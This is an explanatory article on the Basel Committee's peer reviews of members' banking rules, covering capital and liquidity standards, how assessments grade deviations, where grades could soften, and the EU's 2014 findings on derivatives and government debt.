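# The Basel Committee's peer reviews of banking rules: what they detect, and whether the method could verify limits on frontier AI

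## What is the Basel Committee, and why does it review its members' rules?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets minimum international standards for banks, chiefly for the capital and liquid assets they must hold. It cannot make law, so each member country or region writes the standards into its own rules, and may do so late, in part or in a weaker form. Since 2012, the Committee has used experts from its member authorities to compare each member's rules with the agreed text, and it publishes a grade for each. These peer reviews are part of the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP).

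### Members and legal status

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of large industrial economies, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt failed amid turmoil in currency and banking markets. One early aim, according to the Committee's own history, was to ensure that no bank escaped supervision because it operated across borders. Common capital requirements came more than a decade later.

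The Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, which include the European Union and Hong Kong as well as countries. The members listed in the Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* are central banks and supervisory agencies, not finance ministries or parliaments. Four come from the United States: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The European Central Bank and its supervisory arm represent the EU, alongside the national authorities of about eight of its larger banking centres. Russia's central bank is still listed but no longer has access to meetings. The Committee decides by consensus and submits major decisions for endorsement to an oversight body, the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision.

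The Basel Committee (2018) states in its Charter that it has no "formal supranational authority" and that its decisions have no legal force. It relies instead on its members' commitments to apply its standards at home by an agreed date and to undergo reviews of their rules and supervisory practices. The Charter is not a treaty, and the Committee is not an international organisation with its own legal personality, a point that *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* makes in describing it as a source of informal law.

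The Basel Committee is a regulatory network, a group of national authorities that meet regularly, agree on common rules and exchange information while each keeps all its legal powers. It can draft a standard, set a date for its adoption, ask members for documents and data, have their peers review their rules, and publish the findings. It cannot order a parliament to pass a law or an agency to issue a regulation, and it has no authority of its own over any bank. It relies on its members for enforcement and encourages them, as *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) puts it, to use "whatever authority they possess". This encouragement has more effect than it might seem to, because the officials who agree to a standard in Basel often work for the agency that will write the domestic rule.

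They do not always control the outcome, though, because the standards become binding only through each jurisdiction's own rule-making. In the EU, much of Basel III arrived in a regulation that applies in every member state without national legislation. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC each have to consider the rules. The Basel standards used credit ratings to set some capital requirements, but Congress had told US regulators to remove such ratings from their rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, the reform law passed after the financial crisis. The regulators had to devise a substitute, and the reviewers then had to assess whether it was at least as strict, according to the Basel Committee's *Report to G20 Leaders on Basel III implementation* (2012). Under the Charter, a member that cannot avoid departing from the literal text should seek the greatest possible equivalence,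 both in the standard and in its outcome.

Members also decide which banks the rules cover. The Committee intends its standards for "internationally active" banks, a term it had not defined by 2012. At that time the United States required banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposures to follow Basel II, and left other banks on the older Basel I unless they opted in. The review team asked whether a bank with substantial business abroad could fall outside those thresholds, and the American agencies replied that they were confident none did. Members can always go beyond the standards, which are minimums.

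### What the standards require

Basel I, which the Committee released in 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets, each multiplied by a percentage meant to reflect its risk, so a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. A 1996 amendment let banks use internal models, their own methods of estimating risk, to calculate the capital they needed against market losses.

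Basel II, published in 2004, made the requirements more sensitive to risk and let banks use their own estimates in calculating the capital requirement for loans too. It also added a requirement for operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, fraud and similar causes. These minimum requirements formed its "first pillar". The second was supervisors' review of each bank's capital, and the third was public disclosure. In July 2009, a package known as Basel 2.5 tightened the treatment of trading and of securitisation, the repackaging of loans into securities.

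Basel III followed in December 2010. It required banks to hold more and higher-quality capital, and introduced limits that do not depend on risk weights. Its most prominent number is the CET1 ratio, which is Common Equity Tier 1, the highest-quality capital, divided by risk-weighted assets. Basel III raised the minimum ratio from 2% to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that draws on the buffer faces restrictions on its payouts. The Committee completed the package in 2017, when it set an "output floor" that limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's capital requirement.

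Take a constructed bank with loans of 1,000 and CET1 capital of 50. If the loans carry an average risk weight of 50%, then

risk-weighted assets = 1,000 × 50% = 500

CET1 ratio = 50 ÷ 500 = 10%.

The bank is comfortably above the combined minimum and buffer of 7%, which would require capital of 35. If the average weight falls to 40%, with the same loans and the same capital, risk-weighted assets fall to 400 and the ratio rises to 12.5%. If the weight instead stays at 50% but the domestic rules count as capital another 10 of instruments that Basel III excludes, the ratio is 60 ÷ 500, or 12%. The bank cannot absorb any more losses than before in either case. A weak rule can therefore raise the ratio by overstating capital or by understating risk-weighted assets, and a reader who sees only the published percentage cannot tell whether it has.

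The leverage ratio is a check on this. It sets capital against all of a bank's assets and its off-balance-sheet commitments, whatever their risk. For the constructed bank, assuming it has no such commitments, the figure is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%, and no change in risk weights moves it. (A looser definition of capital still would.)

Two of the other standards concern cash and funding, since a bank with ample capital can still fail if its depositors and lenders withdraw their money at once. The Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR) compares a bank's stock of high-quality liquid assets with the net cash outflow it would face over 30 days of stress. The minimum in normal times is 100%, so a bank facing a net outflow of 80 would need at least 80 in liquid assets. The Net Stable Funding Ratio (NSFR) covers a longer period and the whole balance sheet, and addresses the mismatch between assets a bank will hold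 for a long time and funding that may be withdrawn sooner. The large exposures limit caps what a bank can lose if a single borrower or trading partner suddenly fails. These three standards, together with risk-based capital and the leverage ratio, are the main ones against which the reviews compare domestic rules.

### Why the reviews began in 2012

For most of its history, the Committee left adoption of its standards to its members. Before its review programme started, it had never subjected them to peer review and relied on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank for outside scrutiny, according to Das and Byres (2024) in *Basel Committee at 50*. Byres is a former Secretary General of the Committee, so this is partly an insider's account. Stefan Ingves, who chaired the Committee when the reviews began, said in a 2013 speech that he suspected some of the founding governors would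 have opposed creating the Committee had they foreseen such reviews. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, published the speech.

The financial crisis of 2007–09 changed their minds, partly because it discredited the ratios. Ingves (2014) explained how in *Restoring confidence in banks*. In some jurisdictions, the old rules let equity fall to 2% of risk-weighted assets. Banks could make up the other 6% with cheaper, debt-like instruments that turned out to cover losses only after a bank had failed. The constructed bank could have met the 8% minimum with capital of 40, of which 10 was equity, and a 1% loss on its loans would have wiped out that equity. The rules also ignored some falls in the market value of securities. Investors were unwilling to overlook these losses, and began to discount the official ratio just when banks most needed them to believe it.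 Doubts about risk weights outlasted the crisis. Ingves called the variation caused by banks' differing practices "uncomfortably wide", and he thought that national differences in the rules added to it.

Adoption was also uneven. Basel II had been due from the end of 2006. In its report to the G20, the group of major economies whose leaders had endorsed Basel III, the Basel Committee found that 21 of its 27 member countries had fully implemented Basel II by the end of May 2012. The United States was among the other six. Its largest banks were calculating both Basel I and Basel II figures, but Basel I remained the legal minimum. Twenty of the 27 members had fully implemented Basel 2.5, which was due at the end of 2011. Nine of the 29 banks that regulators had named as globally systemic were based in places that had not fully implemented one or both packages. Basel III was due to start in January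 2013, and seven members had yet to publish even draft rules. Some of the late members had major banking systems, and governments had so far faced few consequences for missing a deadline.

The remaining motive was competition. A bank whose home rules assign lower risk weights can carry the same loans on less capital. At a weight of 40% instead of 50%, the example bank needs capital of 40 rather than 50 to report a ratio of 10%, so it can lend more cheaply than a rival under stricter rules. The founders of Basel I already wanted to remove this inequality in 1988. Competition gives every government a reason to care how strict the others' rules are and a temptation to relax its own, which is a fair part of the case for checking them.

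In January 2012 the oversight body endorsed a plan in which each member committed to a detailed peer review and the Committee would publish the results, beginning with reviews of the EU, Japan and the United States. In the Basel Committee's *Basel III liquidity standard and strategy for assessing implementation of standards endorsed* (2012), Mervyn King, then Governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the oversight body, called this "a significant new direction". Publication was the only sanction. The programme's founding document, the Basel Committee's *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment programme* (2012), refers to dialogue among members and "peer pressure if needed". Some members still resisted. Das and Byres mention national interests, banks' complaints about the burden of the new standards, and a feeling in some jurisdictions that the assessments were too mechanical.

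### Three activities under one name

The RCAP covers three kinds of work, which the founding document numbered as levels. Each level relies on different evidence, and readers can easily credit one with findings that only another could produce.

The Basel Committee monitors timeliness through members' own reports. In 2012 it gave each jurisdiction a number for each package of rules, from 1 (no draft published) to 4 (final rule in force); a public dashboard now uses colours instead. Nobody examines the content of the rules at this stage. The final parts of Basel III were due on 1 January 2023. By 30 September 2026, the Committee reports, three-quarters of member jurisdictions had published all the rules, but only 47% had completed implementation. The revised rules on credit risk were in effect in around 85% of jurisdictions and those on market risk in a little over 40%. The count excludes Russia,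 whose entry has not changed since September 2021. The oversight body took stock of the delays in March 2026 but could do little about them. According to the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), it reaffirmed its expectation of full implementation "as soon as possible" and asked the Committee to keep monitoring.

Jurisdictional assessments are the actual peer reviews. A team of experts from other members' authorities compares one member's binding rules with a Basel standard, looks for deviations (points where the domestic rules are weaker), and grades the result by how much those deviations matter. The reviews of every member's risk-based capital rules ran from 2012 to 2016, those of the LCR from 2014 to 2017, and those of the NSFR and large exposures from 2018 to 2025. The Committee has since turned to the leverage ratio, with the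 first reports dated October 2026, and to the revised rules on risk-weighted assets, a round it expects to finish in 2030.

Thematic assessments examine individual banks to check whether those in different countries calculate their ratios consistently. They take place only when the Committee decides to hold one. The Committee has said that members must fully implement the revised rules on risk-weighted assets before it can assess the results.

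In the founding document, this third level covered whether supervisors enforce Basel III and "whether firms are actually complying", which the comparison of rules did not. The current manual, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), describes these thematic assessments more narrowly, as studies of regulatory outcomes made "on an as-needed basis". It excludes the effectiveness of implementation and of supervision from the programme's purpose, and refers readers to the IMF and World Bank's Financial Sector Assessment Program for a review that considers supervisory practice. A country can therefore earn the top grade in a jurisdictional assessment without anyone having checked whether its supervisors enforce the rules.

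## How does an assessment turn a country's rules into a grade?

In a jurisdictional assessment, assessors base the grade on an estimate of how much the deviations of a member's rules from the Basel standards affect the ratios reported by a sample of its banks. They calculate part of the estimate from the banks' figures and use their judgement for the rest.

The Basel Committee sets out the current procedure in its Handbook of November 2025, which covers reviews of the leverage ratio and of the revised rules on risk-weighted assets. Older reports followed earlier versions of the method, including the Handbooks of 2016, 2018 and 2022. Most steps have stayed the same, but some changes affect what a grade means.

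### The year before publication

An assessment takes about a year. It begins when the Committee's Secretariat sends the jurisdiction a self-assessment table for its regulators to record how they have implemented the standard. They also explain which kinds of legal instrument they use and how these rank. They return the table six to eight months before the report is due, and can start collecting data from banks in the meantime.

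While they work on it, the Committee's Secretary General chooses a Team Leader, usually a member of the Committee or an official of similar seniority. The Secretariat then picks the assessors in consultation with the leader. The assessors must be independent of the assessed jurisdiction, and the Secretariat looks for a spread of home regions and, where possible, someone who can check translations. A review of the rules on risk-weighted assets typically has six assessors for one jurisdiction, while a leverage ratio review has four, who usually cover several at once.

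The Team Leader and the assessed authorities also agree on a scoping note, which sets the standards under review, the timetable and the sample of banks. The sample should normally account for at least 60% of the assets, on and off the balance sheet, of all the banks to which the standard applies. The team uses the sample only to measure the effects of weak rules, and may never measure those effects at the other banks. It compares the domestic rules with the standard in full, except on points that the Basel text leaves to national discretion. The report describes how the country has used that discretion, but this does not affect the grade.

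Two assessors cover each part of the standard. The primary assessor goes through it line by line and lists anything in the domestic rules that does not clearly comply. The second assessor normally works from that list rather than the whole regulation, and removes items where the difference in wording has no practical effect. The Committee calls this a "four-eyes" review, but the second assessor mainly removes false alarms and is not well placed to find deviations the first one missed.

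The team sends the shortened list to the authorities and asks for explanations and data. It then discusses the findings with them, in person if the Team Leader thinks a visit is necessary. It may also meet the finance ministry, accountants, rating agencies and banks, and can meet the banks without officials in the room. The banks help the team judge deviations for which there are no figures, but they do not have to prove that they follow the rules.

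About three months before publication, the authorities receive a draft report with preliminary grades. They can comment on it and still change their rules. These changes, called rectifications, count towards the grade if they are final by the cut-off date, two and a half to three months before publication. The authorities may give banks a further transition of up to six months. A member that needs longer to finish a rule can ask for a delay, normally of no more than a quarter, if the new rule would be binding and materially better. The published grade therefore describes the rules after the authorities have seen a draft grade and had a chance to improve it. An annex to the report lists the rectifications, which is a starting point for working out how the rules stood before the review.

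A Review Team of three or four people then checks the draft. Most come from the Committee's working groups, one is a senior member of the Secretariat, and all must be independent of the jurisdiction and the assessors. They consider whether the grades are proportionate to the deviations, rest on adequate analysis and are consistent with earlier assessments. The Committee approves the final report by consensus. The assessed member may comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. If the other members cannot all agree, the report records the minority's view in a footnote. The Committee publishes the report together with the jurisdiction's response.

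### Which documents count as binding

Not every banking requirement is in a statute. Regulators also use guidelines, circulars and other instruments, and the assessors have to decide which of these are rules and which are only advice. They accept any document that binds banks and supervisors in law or in practice. The Basel Committee lists seven tests for this:

1. The instrument belongs to a clear and transparent hierarchy of laws and regulations.
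2. It is public and easy to obtain.
3. The authorities have communicated it properly, and both banks and supervisors regard it as binding.
4. A court would generally be expected to uphold it, and precedent supports that expectation.
5. The consequences of a breach are well understood and have the same practical effect as for a breach of primary law or regulation.
6. Its language is clear and matches the Basel provisions in substance and spirit.
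7. Its substance is likely to stay in force for the foreseeable future.

Some of these tests concern legal form and others concern what people expect. For the third, the team considers whether banks expect a breach to bring a specific sanction or at least the regulator's "general displeasure". A guideline that nobody has litigated can do well on this test in a country where banks rarely defy their supervisor, but less well on the fourth. The Committee does not explain how to weigh a strong result on one test against a weak one on another. The sixth test overlaps with the comparison of texts that the assessors already make.

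Suppose a regulator limits a certain kind of lending through private letters to each bank, and every bank obeys. The letters fail the second test because they are not public, so the team may have to treat the limit as missing even though the banks behave as the Basel text intends. If the regulator instead publishes the limit as a formal notice, cites it when fining a bank, and wins in court, the notice should pass, whatever its title. The Committee still expects laws and regulations to contain the main elements of a standard, and wants guidance and FAQs only to clarify them.

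An instrument can still be binding if the regulator sometimes acts inconsistently with it, for example by using a discretion that the Basel text allows. The team has to judge whether the regulator has applied the instrument in the spirit of the standard. The Committee instructs the team not to judge the foundations of a national legal system, so the team can ask whether a court would probably uphold a rule, but not whether the courts are independent or the supervisor has enough staff to enforce it. If the legal framework has not changed, the team may rely on an earlier team's conclusions about the same type of instrument.

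### How much a deviation changes the ratios

A deviation's effect on the grade depends on its materiality, which is how much it changes, or could change, the ratios the sampled banks report. The team first separates the deviations it can measure from those it cannot.

The constructed bank from the previous section has CET1 capital of 50 and reported risk-weighted assets of 500. Suppose its domestic rules give some loans a lower risk weight than Basel III does, and so leave 50 of risk-weighted assets out of the total. Then

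reported CET1 ratio = 50 ÷ 500 = 10%

ratio under the Basel standard = 50 ÷ 550 = 9.1%.

The deviation overstates the bank's ratio by 0.9 percentage points. The bank would need capital of 55 to report a true 10%. The team makes this kind of calculation for the banks in the sample, using data that reflect the final domestic rules rather than any phase-in. If the exact data do not exist, it looks for a substitute, such as the total amount of the affected loans, the number of banks in that line of business or a published impact study.

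The Handbook contains no formula for combining the results of different banks. If a deviation lowers one bank's true ratio by 3 points and leaves nine others unchanged, the simple average is 0.3 points. That average may understate the deviation's importance if the affected bank is the largest in the country or competes abroad, and the Committee asks teams to consider both possibilities when they judge future effects. The Basel Committee's 2022 Handbook was more specific about timing for the LCR, the 30-day liquidity standard. Because liquidity fluctuates, teams collected data for three dates and concentrated on the one with the highest impact.

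The effects of some deviations cannot be quantified. For example, a domestic rule may omit a requirement about who within a bank must oversee its internal models, or about what the bank must disclose. Other effects could be quantified in principle, but the data are missing. In either case, the team considers how much of the banks' business the provision covers, how many banks and what types it affects, and its likely effect on their risk management and on the information available to investors. It also considers whether the provision is missing entirely or only in part. Two competent teams could reach different conclusions on such a case. In 2018 and 2022 the Committee acknowledged that these assessments rested largely on the teams' "subjective judgment". In 2025 it changed the phrase to "expert judgment" but left the list of considerations almost unchanged.

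The team must also assess whether there is a reasonable chance that a deviation will become significant within three years. For example, a weak rule on a type of security that the sampled banks hardly own has almost no effect today, but it may have a large one if they start buying the security, perhaps because the rule makes it attractive. The team works out realistic scenarios, how likely they are, which banks they would affect and how large the impact could be. It has to ignore any plans to change the rules after the cut-off date, including plans to remove the deviation. If the evidence is poor, the Committee wants the team to take a conservative view. The report must mention even the deviations that the team considers immaterial and explain why they are unlikely to become material.

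Rules that are stricter than the standard do not compensate for a deviation elsewhere. Suppose the constructed bank's home country also sets an unusually high risk weight on another type of loan, which adds 50 to its risk-weighted assets. The two departures cancel out, and the reported 500 is exactly what the Basel standard would produce:

500 + 50 − 50 = 500.

The team nevertheless counts the deviation in full. The Committee reasons that its standards are minimums, which countries are free to exceed, so exceeding one earns no credit towards the others. Stricter rules also may not offset the deviation at every bank. If another bank in the same country made only the loans with the low weight, nothing would correct its overstated ratio. The drawback is that the grade does not measure how strict a country's rules are overall. A country with demanding rules and one large gap can receive a lower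 grade than a country that copies every minimum and goes no further. The report does list the stricter rules in an annex.

### From deviations to an overall grade

The team grades each component of the standard and the standard as a whole. The review of risk-weighted assets has eight components, including credit risk, market risk, operational risk, disclosure and the output floor on the results of internal models. The leverage ratio has four. All the grades use the same scale. Since 2025, they have depended on the combined impact of the deviations on financial stability or on the "international level playing field", the Committee's term for fair competition between banks from different countries.

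| Grade | Definition in the 2025 Handbook |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The team finds no deviations, or the deviations together have no impact |
| Largely compliant | The deviations together have a limited impact |
| Partially non-compliant | The deviations together have a significant impact |
| Non-compliant | The deviations together have a severe impact, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standard |

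A jurisdiction can receive the top grade, "compliant", even if its rules deviate from the standard in several ways, as long as the team thinks the deviations are very unlikely to have any impact.

For each component, the team adds up the effects it can measure and chooses a preliminary grade. It then considers the deviations it cannot measure, which can lower the grade but never raise it, so good measured results do not offset a serious gap in, for example, the oversight of models. Finally, the team checks that the grade fits its definition and must explain in the report any new consideration it introduces at this stage.

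The team reaches the overall grade by the same steps, using the deviations from all components together. The overall grade should also be no more than one notch above the worst component grade, so a jurisdiction with one "partially non-compliant" component should get no better than "largely compliant" overall. The Basel Committee describes this as a "soft expectation" rather than a mechanical rule. More generally, it allows teams to adapt its guidance as long as they describe and explain the changes.

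Continuing the example, suppose the deviation of 50 concerns credit risk and the team finds another, worth 10 of risk-weighted assets, in the operational risk rules. Together they reduce the ratio to 50 ÷ 560, or 8.9%, which is 1.1 points below the reported figure. The Handbook has no table that converts a change in the ratio into "limited" or "significant", so the team has to decide on the grade, guided mainly by the impact of other findings and the grades that earlier teams gave in similar cases.

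Adding up the separate effects of deviations can also give the wrong result, because of the output floor. Suppose that the constructed bank's internal models produce risk-weighted assets of 500, and that the floor, which depends on the standard risk weights, is 480 under the domestic rules. Because the floor is below 500, it has no effect. The team finds two deviations in the standard weights, each of which lowers the floor by 15. If it corrects either one alone, the floor rises to 495 and the bank's total stays at 500, so each deviation appears harmless. If it corrects both, the floor rises to 510, the bank's total rises with it, and the CET1 ratio falls from 10% to 9.8%. For the overall grade, the Committee therefore requires teams to remove all the deviations at once and recalculate the total.

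### What changed between 2016 and 2025

The table compares four editions of the Handbook. For the 2018 and 2022 editions, the first row refers to the general method that applies to all reviews.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures for materiality | None; mentions thresholds as guidelines | None | None | None; mentions benchmarks |
| Overall grade at most one notch above worst component | Firm limit | Firm limit | Soft expectation | Soft expectation |
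| Name of third grade | Materially non-compliant | Materially non-compliant | Materially non-compliant | Partially non-compliant |
| Can a stricter rule offset a deviation? | Only if it fully and directly addresses it | No | No | No |
| Review Team's opinion on substance over form | Not mentioned | On request | Expected | Expected |
| Visits to the jurisdiction | Expected | Expected for reviews of one jurisdiction | Where necessary | Where necessary |
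| Temporary non-compliant grade for late rules | No | No | No | Yes |

Numerical thresholds would make grades easier to predict and compare. In 2016 the Basel Committee referred to such thresholds but described them as "guidelines, not as hard limits", and it did not publish them. The argument against hard limits is that they invite disputes over decimal places, and that an effect of 0.5 points may matter little in one banking system and a great deal in another. Without published thresholds, outside readers can see that a team called an impact "limited" but cannot check that label against a number.

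The third grade, still one notch above the bottom, has been renamed from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant". The new name sounds milder, but the change in the definition matters more. Under the older editions, a jurisdiction could receive this grade either because it had failed to satisfy key provisions of the standard or because its rules differed in ways that could materially affect stability or competition. In 2025 the Committee dropped the first reason and kept only the combined impact of the differences. A country that leaves out a key provision with little effect on its banks could have been "materially non-compliant" on a literal reading of the old definition, and might now be "largely compliant". The difference in practice may be smaller, since the older editions already told teams to base grades largely on impact, but it is still a reason for caution when comparing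 a grade from 2014 with one from 2026.

"Substance over form" means that assessors should look at what a rule achieves and not only at how its words compare with the Basel text. The Basel Committee wrote in 2016 that an assessment was not a "word for word" comparison. In 2018 it made substance over form one of the Team Leader's main responsibilities and allowed for an opinion from the Review Team on whether the assessors had respected it. By 2022 this opinion had become a normal part of each review. The emphasis on substance partly answers the complaint, which Das and Byres report from some jurisdictions, that the assessments were too mechanical. A team that considers effects will not penalize a country for a clumsy translation, but it also has more freedom to excuse a real difference, because it has to decide when two outcomes are close enough.

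Other changes made the reviews stricter. A single deviation can affect two components, for instance when both rely on the same definition. Before 2025, the team could choose to count it only in the component it affected most. Now the team must normally count it in both. Since 2018, a stricter rule has not been allowed to offset a deviation, even when the rule directly addresses the same problem. In such a case, however, a team that looks at substance might conclude that there is no deviation.

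Assessors can grade only final rules, so without the temporary grade, a member that kept postponing its rules might have had no grade to compare with those of other members. Under the 2025 Handbook, a member is "non-compliant" by default if it has not published final rules for every applicable component by a set date, which is 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio and 1 January 2028 for the revised rules on risk-weighted assets. The Committee shows this grade in the public summary on its website. When the member publishes its rules, the entry changes to "to be determined" until an assessment is complete.

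The default depends on publication, so a member can avoid it by publishing final rules, even if they take effect gradually over many years. The Committee deals with this separately by treating any transition that the Basel text does not provide for, or that lasts longer than the text allows, as a deviation. The team measures the effect as it will stand on the same set date. If a temporary discount leaves 50 of the constructed bank's risk-weighted assets out of the total in 2026 but only 10 on 1 January 2028, the team counts 10. The ratio would be 50 ÷ 510, or 9.8%, and the deviation would look much smaller than in 2026. The report must also describe how the remaining effect will fade.

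### Where a grade could soften

The assessors come from authorities whose own rules other members will review. An official who writes a harsh report on another member may expect harsh treatment in return, which is a reason to be lenient. Assessors also have a reason to be strict, because their countries' banks compete with those of the member under review. Assessors must be independent of the jurisdiction they assess, so they cannot grade their own country, but all members still share an interest in lenient reviews. The Handbooks do not show which motive is stronger. The grades themselves will provide better evidence, especially those given to powerful members such as the EU and the United States.

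The assessed authorities have several chances to influence the result. They agree to the sample of banks, supply much of the data, and see the preliminary grades before the Review Team does. Each of these has a justification, since nobody else has the data and experts from abroad can easily misread a foreign regulation, and each is subject to checks. The Secretariat can recommend changes to the sample to avoid bias. The assessors must document their assumptions and calculations well enough for the Review Team to examine the analysis independently, and the Review Team can ask for the underlying information. The Basel Committee also states that the report should not become "a matter of negotiation" with the authorities, but this is only an instruction, and its effect depends on the Team Leader.

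A jurisdiction may also avoid a low grade when the meaning of the Basel text is disputed. If the team and the authorities cannot settle the meaning during the assessment, the team may leave the question out and refer it to the Committee. If the Committee later decides that the jurisdiction's reading was wrong, it will not revise the grade for that reason. This is fair to a regulator that had to apply an unclear text, and the clarification benefits every member, but it also gives jurisdictions a reason to argue that a provision is ambiguous.

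The checks after the assessment have become lighter. Under the 2018 Handbook, the Basel Committee's Peer Review Board approved every team and had to clear every report. The board consisted of the Committee's chairman, the chairman of the working group that oversaw the programme, and the Secretary General. The working group, which represented the members, also discussed every draft. Since 2022 the board has dealt only with disputes referred to it, and the working group's successor discusses a draft only if it raises a question of method or interpretation. The Review Team is now the main check. This probably saves time, and it avoids repeating the same discussion at three levels. But if the assessors and the authorities are both content with a generous grade, only the team's three or four reviewers are likely to examine it closely before it reaches the Committee.

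Other safeguards have survived from the older system. The working group receives drafts without the grades, so its members can debate a point of method without knowing whose grade depends on the outcome. The Secretariat's Head of Basel III Implementation, who helps the team and the authorities work together on every assessment, takes no part in the Review Team's checks. One dissenting member cannot block a report, since the Committee can record the objection in a footnote.

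Once a report is published, outsiders can partly judge the grade for themselves. They can read the list of deviations, a summary of the materiality analysis and the jurisdiction's reply, and a rival regulator or a bank analyst can argue that an impact described as "limited" was significant. But preliminary findings and grades are confidential. If a draft grade of "partially non-compliant" becomes "largely compliant" in the final report, the public sees any rectifications that contributed to the change but not the discussions. Everyone who assesses, reviews or approves a grade before publication comes from the Committee's members, its observers or its Secretariat.

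## Which departures from Basel III have the reviews found?

In the EU, the largest departures from Basel III were exemptions that legislators had deliberately written into law. These exemptions reduced the capital that banks needed for loans to small businesses, holdings of government debt and derivatives with certain customers. In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, and on the same day it graded the American rules "largely compliant". The UK has since received that grade on three other standards.

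### The record by round

The first round covered risk-based capital. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* lists reports on 19 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, between October 2012 and December 2016. The EU and the United States each had a preliminary report in 2012 and a full one in 2014. The first reports on the Liquidity Coverage Ratio, for Hong Kong and Mexico, came out in March 2015, and the last in October 2017. In June 2016 the Committee also published reports on the rules for systemically important banks in China, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and the United States.

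The round on the Net Stable Funding Ratio (NSFR) and large exposures took much longer. Saudi Arabia's reports came out in September 2018 and the UK's in December 2025. The Committee revised its Handbook in between, so grades from this round may rest on different versions of the method. The Committee describes the round as covering all members, but its list has no report on Russia for either standard.

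The three rounds and the first leverage ratio reports contain about 80 overall grades. The table covers only the two capital reports of December 2014 and the most recent reports.

| Standard | Jurisdiction | Report | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based capital | European Union | December 2014 | Materially non-compliant |
| Risk-based capital | United States | December 2014 | Largely compliant |
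| NSFR | United Kingdom | December 2025 | Largely compliant |
| Large exposures | United Kingdom | December 2025 | Largely compliant |
| Leverage ratio | Canada | October 2026 | Largely compliant |
| Leverage ratio | United Kingdom | October 2026 | Largely compliant |
| Leverage ratio | Australia | October 2026 | Compliant |
| Leverage ratio | Japan | October 2026 | Compliant |
| Leverage ratio | Korea | October 2026 | Compliant |
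| Leverage ratio | Switzerland | October 2026 | Compliant |

### How the EU came to be "materially non-compliant"

An official from Canada's banking supervisor led the EU review, with six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. The team examined a law that had been in force for only six months at the cut-off date of June 2014, mainly the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), which applied directly to around 8,000 banks across the EU. Much of the detail was still missing. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks, had submitted almost 70 binding standards, of which 32 were in force, and expected to issue another 45 by the end of 2015.

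To measure deviations, the team used a sample of 20 banks, including all 14 of the EU's globally systemic banks and three subsidiaries of foreign banks. The EBA ran the calculations and, to protect the banks' anonymity, gave the team only summary statistics. The team accepted the quality of the data "in good faith". Because it never saw figures for individual banks, in most cases it could not tell whether a deviation mattered more in one member state than in another. The EU authorities called most of the estimates a fair approximation.

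The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) graded eight of the 14 components "compliant", including the capital buffers, the disclosure requirements, and the rules on internal models for market risk. It graded four "largely compliant": the definition of capital, securitisation, and the standardised approaches to credit risk and market risk, in which banks use weights set by regulators instead of their own estimates. It graded the internal-ratings approach to credit risk, in which banks use their own estimates, "materially non-compliant". It gave the worst grade, "non-compliant", to the rules on counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a derivative or similar contract defaults.

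#### Derivatives

The "non-compliant" grade came from exemptions from the charge for credit valuation adjustment (CVA). A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Suppose a bank holds a derivative that would be worth 100 if the customer were certain to pay. Because the customer might not pay, the bank deducts 2 and values the contract at 98. That deduction is the CVA. If the customer's finances deteriorate and the deduction rises to 6, the bank loses 4, although the customer has not defaulted and may eventually pay in full. The charge is the capital that Basel III requires banks to hold against such losses.

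The CRR exempted derivatives with several types of customer from the requirement. The exemption did not make the risk go away, since the value of the swap in the example still falls by 4. It only meant that the bank did not need capital for that loss. Suppose the charge on the exempt contracts would have added 40 to the risk-weighted assets of the constructed bank from the earlier sections, which reports a CET1 ratio of 50 ÷ 500, or 10%. Its ratio under the Basel standard would be

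50 ÷ 540 = 9.3%.

The team called this a major deviation and considered it especially important because banks trade swaps in a global market. A bank that needs no capital for a contract's CVA risk can offer the customer a better price than a foreign rival that must hold capital for it.

The EU authorities accepted that their rule deviated from the standard and that the deviation was material. They objected to changing the law then because the Committee had decided in September 2014 to make major changes to the CVA standard, including giving banks more scope to reduce the charge by hedging. The authorities suggested that EU law could adopt such a standard more easily. Their objection was reasonable, since legislators would have had to amend the law twice within a few years. But the Committee revises its standards often, and a member that could wait for the next revision whenever one was in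 progress would rarely have to comply with the current text.

#### Government debt

The other deviation that the team thought needed new legislation concerned loans to governments. Under the Basel standard, a bank that uses internal ratings may permanently keep some business on the standardised approach, but only if it is insignificant in size and risk. The CRR let banks keep far more on that approach, including their exposures to central governments, regional and local authorities, public bodies and other companies in the same group.

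The exclusion raised the reported ratios because much of the sampled banks' government debt qualified for a standardised risk weight of zero. An internal model would normally give it a small positive weight. If the constructed bank also holds 200 of government bonds, these add nothing to its risk-weighted assets under the standardised approach. With a weight of 5% from its own model they would add 10, and the CET1 ratio would be

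50 ÷ 510 = 9.8%.

The 5% weight is only an illustration, but the volumes were large. Sovereign exposures that banks had left on the standardised approach, permanently or for a transitional period, made up 9% of the sampled banks' total on- and off-balance-sheet exposures. The team concluded from the banks' data that the permanent exclusion generally overstated CET1 ratios materially. The direction of the effect depends on the borrower, because for many other governments the standardised weight can be higher than the bank's own estimate.

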